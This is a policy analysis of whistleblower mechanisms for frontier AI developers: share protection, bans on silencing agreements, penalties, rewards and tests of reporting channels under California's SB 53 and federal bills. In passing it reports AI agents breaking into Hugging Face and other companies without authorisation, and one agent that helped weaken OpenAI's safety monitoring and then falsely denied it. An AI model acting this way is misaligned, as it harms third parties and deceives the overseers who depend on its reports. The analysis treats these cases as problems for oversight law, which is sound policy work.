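Reporting outside the company can cost an AI engineer much more than her salary. Shares make up a large part of the pay at many developers, and employees of a private company often have to wait for it to arrange a sale, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. If an engineer holds shares worth $2 million and thinks there is a 10% chance the company will find a way to cancel them, her expected loss is $200,000 before legal fees. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers complained more when unemployment benefits rose, so protecting engineers against a loss of this size could plausibly increase reporting.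 The federal bills do not clearly treat canceling shares as retaliation, and Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence saying that it is.

The bills also leave a gap on confidentiality agreements, because they stop a company from enforcing one against a whistleblower only after she has spoken up. An employee still deciding whether to report may believe the agreement binds her. Sayidali and her co-authors want an AI version of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which imposing such an agreement is a violation. They cite a Government Accountability Office finding that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

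They also concede that companies keep writing these clauses, despite a record number of SEC cases in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. So a ban needs someone to check compliance. Checking would be easier with AI developers than with listed companies, because there are so few developers. A regulator could demand every developer's standard employment and severance agreements once a year and read them in a week, without technical knowledge of AI. California already bars employers from adopting policies that prevent whistleblowing, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, so the state would be adding inspection to an existing ban.

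Some of the people who find dangers are not employees. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that Senator Grassley's bill leaves out evaluators who test models under contract, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. They wrote the analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Unpaid researchers are even more exposed, because a developer can cancel their accounts. Brundage and co-authors propose legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research, which would protect some of these researchers.

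Lawyers disagree about how far protection should extend. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a state report, advised against a general recommendation to protect people who report breaches of internal company policy. Companies might write fewer or vaguer policies if every one carried legal risk. SB 53 later took a middle course by making only the published safety framework binding. AIWI (2026) would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. That would help an employee whose regulator ignores her, but publishing details of a model's dangerous abilities could also help people misuse them.

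The weakest part of the mechanism is probably the regulator. Arnold and Llerena argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. A manager at an AI developer who knows this has less reason to fear an outside report than a finance director who could be reported to the SEC. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a dedicated office with enough staff to sort tips and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. The proposed office could also offer visas to foreign informants, who may otherwise lose their right to stay in the country along with their job.

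Thirty cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers support the idea that people report outside their organisation when their first report fails. Half of the first reports went to someone outside the organisation, compared with more than 80% of the last ones. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. These figures describe famous people who succeeded in exposing something, so they are probably weak evidence about engineers whose managers quickly fix the problem they report.

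Managers may also respond to the threat by sharing information with fewer people. Lin and colleagues found that foreign companies moved accounting jobs away from the United States after the SEC began to pay whistleblowers. An AI developer could restrict test results to a handful of staff and cite the risk of espionage. Because that risk is real, a regulator would struggle to prove another motive. Inspection would help because an inspector with access to the records could see the results even if few employees had.

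There is a strong case that a ban on silencing agreements would carry over, because these agreements work in much the same way at a bank, a shoe retailer or an AI company. Good evidence also supports protection from retaliation, including the fall in workplace injuries that Johnson and colleagues found. The claim that managers will listen more to internal reports is only moderately supported, since no study in the older industries observed that change directly.

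### Lower penalties for self-disclosure

Reducing penalties for firms that report their own violations works only if there is a penalty to reduce and some chance that the regulator would have found the violation anyway. Neither condition is assured for AI developers. OpenAI might not have been legally required to disclose the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation.

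Suppose a developer skips a promised test, releases a model two months early and earns an extra $50 million. The state copies the EPA's Audit Policy, so a company that confesses gives up its gain but escapes the $1 million penalty. Confession then pays only if the chance of detection is above

50 ÷ (50 + 1) ≈ 98%

If the state cannot take back the gain, the developer keeps at least $49 million whether it confesses or not. For an accident that earned the developer nothing, the threshold is zero, and even a small discount favours disclosure. However, bad publicity could easily cost more than $1 million, so the discount would have little influence unless the state kept the report confidential. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, but this leaves the public and other developers uninformed.

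Developers also have to notice the violation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report. An AI version of the Audit Policy could reserve its full discount for violations found through systematic checks and require developers to keep their logs, so that an inspector can establish when the first warning appeared.

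Disclosures to the EPA were mostly of paperwork violations, which suggests that the main danger is companies disclosing trivial problems. An AI developer could report dozens of minor cases of agents misbehaving and leave a regulator with two technical staff no time to look for anything worse.

The disclosures of 2026 were more serious than this. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. An outside vendor had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic searched without any promise of a lighter penalty. This episode suggests that developers' logs contain important incidents that nobody has looked for, and that one company's disclosure can prompt another to look.

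But it came during a scandal, when failing to disclose had become risky. When there is no scandal, a legal duty to disclose could give a developer a reason to search less thoroughly for problems. A regulator could counter this by checking a random sample of each developer's logs against its disclosures. The regulator should keep sampling after a developer discloses a problem, because Stafford found that environmental inspectors almost stopped visiting sites that had reported their own violations.

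The case for this mechanism is weak at present penalties. It would become moderately strong for accidents if lawmakers widened the definition of a reportable incident and raised the fines. It would remain weak for deliberate shortcuts because, as Admati and colleagues object, a cheaper settlement can make misconduct more attractive.

### Testing the reporting channel

Soltes could test company hotlines because they were open to outsiders and replies were easy to observe. The channel SB 53 requires is for certain employees and may be behind a staff login, so an outsider would need legal authority to use it.

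Without such tests, outside raters have to rely on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for a "strong speak-up culture", citing a sentence about reporting channels in Microsoft's own framework. In 2025, none of the major AI companies published figures on how well their channels worked, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust those channels.

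An authority such as California's attorney general could run a better test. A statute would give it the right to a few ordinary staff accounts at each developer. One director and one technician would know that a test was coming, but not when. The technician would place a false record in a project that no real decision depends on, such as a log showing that a safety test stopped after 40 of its 200 questions even though the summary records a pass. Some weeks later, the authority would report anonymously through the channel that the summary looks wrong. The report would not accuse anyone by name. The authority would reveal the exercise once the investigators reached a conclusion, or after 60 days.

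A statute could remove the liability for false statements that had helped to keep Soltes from making accusations. The planted record would then let the authority observe the investigation as well as the reply:

| What the authority would measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Time to the first reply | No reply within two weeks |
| Monthly updates | None, or the same text each month |
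| Who can read the report | The manager of the project it concerns |
| Quality of the investigation | Nobody opens the log, or the investigator misses the error |
| Protection of anonymity | Someone searches access records to identify the author |
| Reporting to directors | The case is missing from the next quarterly report |

Testing a channel more often makes failures easier to detect but can disrupt its work. If a channel mishandles one report in ten, 12 tests a year have a 72% chance of revealing at least one failure (1 − 0.9¹²), while four tests have only a 34% chance. But a channel limited to catastrophic risk may receive few real reports. If it gets 20 a year, 12 tests would make up more than a third of all the reports it receives, and investigators might start to treat awkward reports as drills. Four tests a year would cause less disruption and would still have a 94% chance of revealing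 at least one failure in a channel that mishandles half its reports, but they would be too few to rank one developer above another.

Companies could also prepare for the test without improving. Carnival sent secret teams to its ships to fix problems before the auditors came, and a developer could train its staff to answer every message politely within a day. The planted error makes this harder, because staff have to investigate to find it. Even so, a company might investigate a faulty log carefully but treat a complaint about its chief executive differently.

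The inference is strong for mechanical faults, because web forms and inboxes fail in the same ways at any company. It is weak for misconduct, because Soltes measured the condition of the hotlines but did not track violations at firms that repaired them. The test is still worth running because it is cheap.

Test reports would need to be paired with an anonymous staff survey, because the person filing one already knows the channel exists and has nothing to lose by using it. Carnival's monitor used such surveys to learn that many employees were still afraid to speak up. The authority, rather than the employer, should ask AI staff whether they could find the channel, whether they had seen a serious safety problem in the past year, and whether they had reported it.

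## Mechanisms that would not carry over unchanged

An authority can test the reporting channel of any company that has one, but other tools from older industries depend on conditions that are mostly missing for frontier AI developers. The SEC can pay informants because it collects large penalties, which it can do because falsifying financial accounts is illegal. Researchers could estimate the effects of some of these tools because they had thousands of firms to compare. Lawmakers would have to change the tools to use them on AI developers. Nobody has tried these changes on AI developers, so any prediction of how the companies and their staff would respond is inference.

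### Rewards paid as a share of the penalty

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. If California copied the SEC's top award rate of 30%, the largest award for one violation would be $300,000, because the act caps penalties at $1 million per violation (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text). Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He didn't lose the shares, because OpenAI backed down, but an employee thinking of speaking out might fear a loss of that size.

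An employee also has to allow for the chance that her tip leads nowhere. If she thinks it has one chance in four of producing the maximum penalty, the award is worth $75,000 to her on average. To balance a certain loss of $2 million, the penalty would have to be

$2 million ÷ (0.30 × 0.25) ≈ $26.7 million

Some proposals have included larger penalties. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliating against whistleblowers. Lawmakers could use the same formula for safety violations.

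| Basis of the penalty | Largest penalty | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Earlier version of SB 53 | $10 million | $3 million |
| 10% of computing costs of $300 million | $30 million | $9 million |
| 1% of revenue of $5 billion | $50 million | $15 million |

The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That averages about $5 million per whistleblower, although a few very large awards account for much of the total.

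Qui tam suits have a more basic problem because damages under the False Claims Act are three times what the government lost, and a developer that skips a safety test has usually taken nothing from the government. A developer that lied about its tests to win a federal contract might be an exception.

Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanction, or more, because whistleblowers may give up well-paid careers and lose friends in a close-knit industry. They add that sanctions must be high enough to offset what a company expects to gain by breaking the law, which SB 53's are not. Their 30 cases provide little evidence about rewards, since only four of the whistleblowers used a procedure that could have paid them. At least 26 had a moral motive, which money might weaken. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting but conclude that the benefits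 of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks.

A fixed award does not depend on the size of the penalty. On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced payments of $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges over healthcare fraud or fraud on certain government programmes. The department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) specifies that the case need not end in a large fine or forfeiture. Informants get the money early in the prosecution and can still qualify for a larger award later.

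This scheme would suit AI developers only with a larger award and a different trigger. Gitau and colleagues cite median self-reported pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, so $30,000 is less than three weeks' pay. SB 53 has no criminal penalties, so a breach of the act alone could not lead to charges. A state could instead pay $3 million whenever its regulator confirms that a tip exposed a serious violation. Five awards a year would cost $15 million, which a levy on the largest developers could cover. Employees would also have less reason to let a violation continue, because the award would not grow with the penalty.

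Beri and Baker warn that a reward should always be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise an employee and her company could agree to break the law, collect the reward, pay the penalty and share the difference. With a $3 million reward and a $1 million penalty, they would have $2 million to share. A company with $500 million in revenue is unlikely to risk its reputation for that, but two employees might stage a violation and leave the company to pay the penalty. The Justice Department's scheme excludes people who actively took part in the fraud, and a state could do the same.

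Gitau and colleagues also suggest letting whistleblowers who suffer retaliation receive their unvested shares early, which they compare to an SEC reward. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give a dismissed whistleblower double back pay, but it is unclear whether courts would count shares as back pay. Shares make up 44% to 57% of an Anthropic engineer's pay in the same figures. An engineer out of work for a year would get about $1.1 million if the court counted both shares and cash, and $480,000 to $620,000 if it counted only cash.

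Protecting shares is probably a better first step than paying rewards. It addresses the loss AI employees are known to fear, and the company pays whether or not a regulator collects a penalty. But it helps only employees who can prove retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would make this easier by presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the company showed otherwise.

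### Concerns that break no law

Grassley's bill offers no rewards. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress typically creates rewards only when it passes standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

An accountant who reports a false invoice can point to the rule it breaks. An AI engineer who thinks her company's test for dangerous biological abilities is too easy may have no rule to point to. If the company ran the test it had promised and published the result accurately, it broke no rule by releasing the model, even if the model is dangerous. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) attributes this gap to statutes designed for industries with familiar risks.

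A law can protect an engineer's warning without defining an offence. Grassley's bill would cover warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger. Gitau and colleagues object that the bill also makes protection depend on a company's "failure to appropriately respond". The engineer would have to prove both that the danger was real and that the response was inadequate, while the company could point to a two-day review as its response.

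Penalties, and rewards that depend on them, need a more clearly defined offence. A rule requiring approval before release could create one, because releasing an unapproved model would be illegal regardless of its dangers. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes such a system, argues that ordinary whistleblower protections would apply once the rules specified which actions were illegal, though the new risks of AI might still call for additional protections or rewards.

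Lawmakers could also prohibit specific acts, such as deleting a test log or reporting a test as complete when it stopped early. Records can prove these acts, as they can prove false bills. But these prohibitions would not cover the engineer's complaint about an easy test, and a long list of them could soon be out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and favors holding developers to their own safety commitments. SB 53 takes that approach, and how well it works depends on how well the commitments are written.

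Even an existing duty can be too uncertain to enforce. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, under the EU's AI Act, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason. An employee who knew about the incident would have faced the same uncertainty.

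Percentage rewards are better suited to export controls. Smuggling AI chips into China is already illegal, and Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could bring cases to the agency that enforces the ban. An informant would only have to show that chips went to a prohibited destination, not that a model was dangerous.

Companies sometimes pay for reports of problems that break no law. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes programmes at Google and OpenAI that reward people for finding security flaws. OpenAI's programme covered the software around its models, not the models themselves. Developers could extend such payments to dangerous model behaviour. But a company is unlikely to pay for evidence that its managers ignored a warning, so an independent fund would be a better source of money for those reports.

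### Punishment after the harm

A company that overcharges Medicare can usually pay the money back, and triple damages can make the fraud unprofitable. Neither is possible if an AI model causes more damage than its developer can pay for.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can earn another $2 billion by releasing a model before it has finished testing. The early release has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is

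1% × $20 trillion = $200 billion

A court cannot take more than the company has, so its expected loss is at most

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

The release is profitable for the company even though the expected harm is 100 times the gain. A larger fine would not help, because the company could not pay it. If its chief executive thinks the chance of disaster is only 0.01%, the expected loss falls to $10 million. The studies of older industries did not test deterrence under these conditions, so this argument rests on theory.

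Courts could imprison executives whose companies cannot pay, but an executive who does not expect a disaster has little reason to fear punishment for one. Punishment also takes time. In Beri and Baker's cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end, the wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years. A court may recover some of the money from a three-year fraud, but it cannot reverse deaths or recall a dangerous model that thieves have copied.

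Regulators could instead penalise risky conduct before it causes harm, as police fine drivers for speeding even if they don't crash. SB 53 does this by penalising developers that break their own frameworks, but the penalty is only $1 million per violation. A higher penalty for skipping a test could deter developers because it would apply without a disaster, when the company could still pay.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals under which the government could also block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI. The third, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding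 federal safety standards.

Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given the pace of AI.

If a regulator could halt a release, early reports would be more valuable. An engineer who told the regulator on Tuesday about a failed test could prevent a release on Friday. Under SB 53, the attorney general could only seek a penalty later. A mistaken report could also halt a safe model, so the regulator would need enough technical staff to check the evidence within days.

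Punishment after the fact would still be useful for harm that a developer can pay for. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would suit a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Compulsory insurance could make liability somewhat more useful, since an insurer with money at stake would want to inspect the developer, but no insurer could cover $20 trillion in harm.

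### Too few developers to compare

Berger and Lee studied more than 1,800 companies, and Stafford had records on about 631,000 hazardous waste sites, but only a few companies develop frontier AI. Suppose there are six, a new rule covers three of them, and all three then have better safety records than the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even this perfect result would occur by chance one time in 20 if the rule did nothing.

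A real comparison would be even harder because California, New York and Illinois regulate many of the same companies. Smaller developers could serve as a comparison group, but they differ in size and in what their models can do.

Outcomes are also hard to measure when disasters are rare. If each of six developers has a serious accident once every 50 years on average, together they will average 1.2 accidents per decade. The chance of a decade with none is about 30%, and a new law that halved the risk would raise it only to about 55%. Ten years without a serious accident would therefore be weak evidence that the law worked.

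Researchers could study models, tests or projects instead of companies. Six developers that each produce 60 internal versions a year would provide 360 versions to examine, and an inspector could record whether staff completed every promised test on each one. These are not 360 independent observations, because the same managers and habits affect all the versions at one company. If the correlation between versions at the same company is 0.2, the usual adjustment when comparing companies is

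360 ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.2) ≈ 28

The 360 versions would then be about as informative as 28 independent ones. A regulator could avoid much of this loss by randomly choosing which projects within each company get additional inspections. But staff on the other projects would hear about the inspections and might become more careful too, which would hide part of the effect.

Inspection is easier in a small industry. The EPA and the states have to ration visits among hundreds of thousands of sites, but an AI regulator could keep a team at every frontier developer, so it would not need to estimate the best inspection rate from past violations. However, inspectors would deal with the same few companies for years and might hope to work for them, which could make them lenient. Rotating inspectors and limiting their later employment at those companies could reduce that risk.

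The attorney general's yearly summary of employee reports under SB 53 may also contain little detail, because it must be anonymised and leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. If only four people at two companies have made reports, almost any detail could identify one of them.

### Witnesses and what they may share

Rewards and legal protection both depend on somebody inside the company knowing about a problem, having evidence of it and being allowed to hand that evidence over. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases understood the general scope of the wrongdoing, and most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. However, an AI developer may give only a few people access to a full set of test results.

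Lin and colleagues found that foreign companies responded to the SEC's whistleblower rewards by moving accounting jobs out of the United States. AI developers could likewise move safety testing abroad, but this would probably be difficult because testers need access to secret models and close contact with the people who build them. A developer could more easily restrict access to information, for example by dividing a test among several teams and letting only two managers see the combined results.

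A developer could also change job descriptions. SB 53's special protections depend on whether an employee is responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, so a company that assigns this responsibility to 10 people instead of 50 may shrink the protected group without moving anyone. There is no public evidence that a developer has done any of this to avoid whistleblowers.

Researchers could look for narrowing access to test results, much as Lin and colleagues tracked accountants. Inspectors could collect each developer's access lists and count how many people can see complete test results before and after a new law. Lawmakers could also require developers to give full access to certain people, such as a board safety committee and several named staff from different departments.

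AI agents could reduce the number of witnesses to misconduct even if nobody intends it. Suppose 20 engineers run safety tests and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting a falsified result. The chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If two engineers supervise agents that do the same work, the chance falls to 19%. The engineers may also notice less, because they see a summary instead of each test.

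A developer could configure its agents to flag suspicious instructions to an outside inspector, but it could reconfigure them later. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, an agent had helped weaken the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Complete logs would be a better substitute for human witnesses if neither the project team nor the agents could alter them. The SAFE draft would also allow a federal agency to require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. That requirement is mainly meant to keep people in control, but it would also mean that some potential human witnesses remain.

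Some employees who have evidence may not be free to share it. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the attorney general, and this should cover reports that contain trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who give trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer whose company has broken no law could therefore be protected for warning about a danger but still be unsure whether she may attach the test results.

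Companies can also redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The retention requirement preserves evidence for an investigation, but outsiders will not know what to ask for unless an insider tells them.

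Problems in government work are harder to report. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An employee who sees a dangerous model in a classified project cannot simply send the evidence to California officials. She would need a federal office whose staff have security clearance and a law that explicitly lets her report there.

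Gitau and colleagues propose treating it as retaliation when an employer withdraws an employee's visa petition because she made a report. The government would let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. She would not have to win her case first, because she might otherwise have to leave the country before it ended.

### Finance before its laws matured

Supporters of AI whistleblower laws can reply that finance once had some of the same gaps. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offered no rewards for reporting. According to Gitau and colleagues, narrow readings of the act by the Labor Department led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 retaliation complaints. Many failed because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also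 covered employees of contractors. Outside evaluators at AI developers are in a similar position to those employees, so lawmakers could extend protection to them too.

The reply is persuasive about rewards, silencing agreements and who counts as a whistleblower, because legislators created those gaps and can close them. It is partly right about undefined wrongs, since accounting rules also developed over time, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether an AI model is safe. It is much weaker on irreversible harm and the small number of developers, because no whistleblower law can change either.

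Sayidali and colleagues point out that finance got its laws only after catastrophes, and argue that Congress should not wait for an equivalent catastrophe in AI. Finance also had 1,600 early complaints that showed where the law was failing. A few AI developers may produce only a handful of cases in a decade, so an unclear phrase such as "failure to appropriately respond" could discourage employees from reporting for years before a court clarified it.
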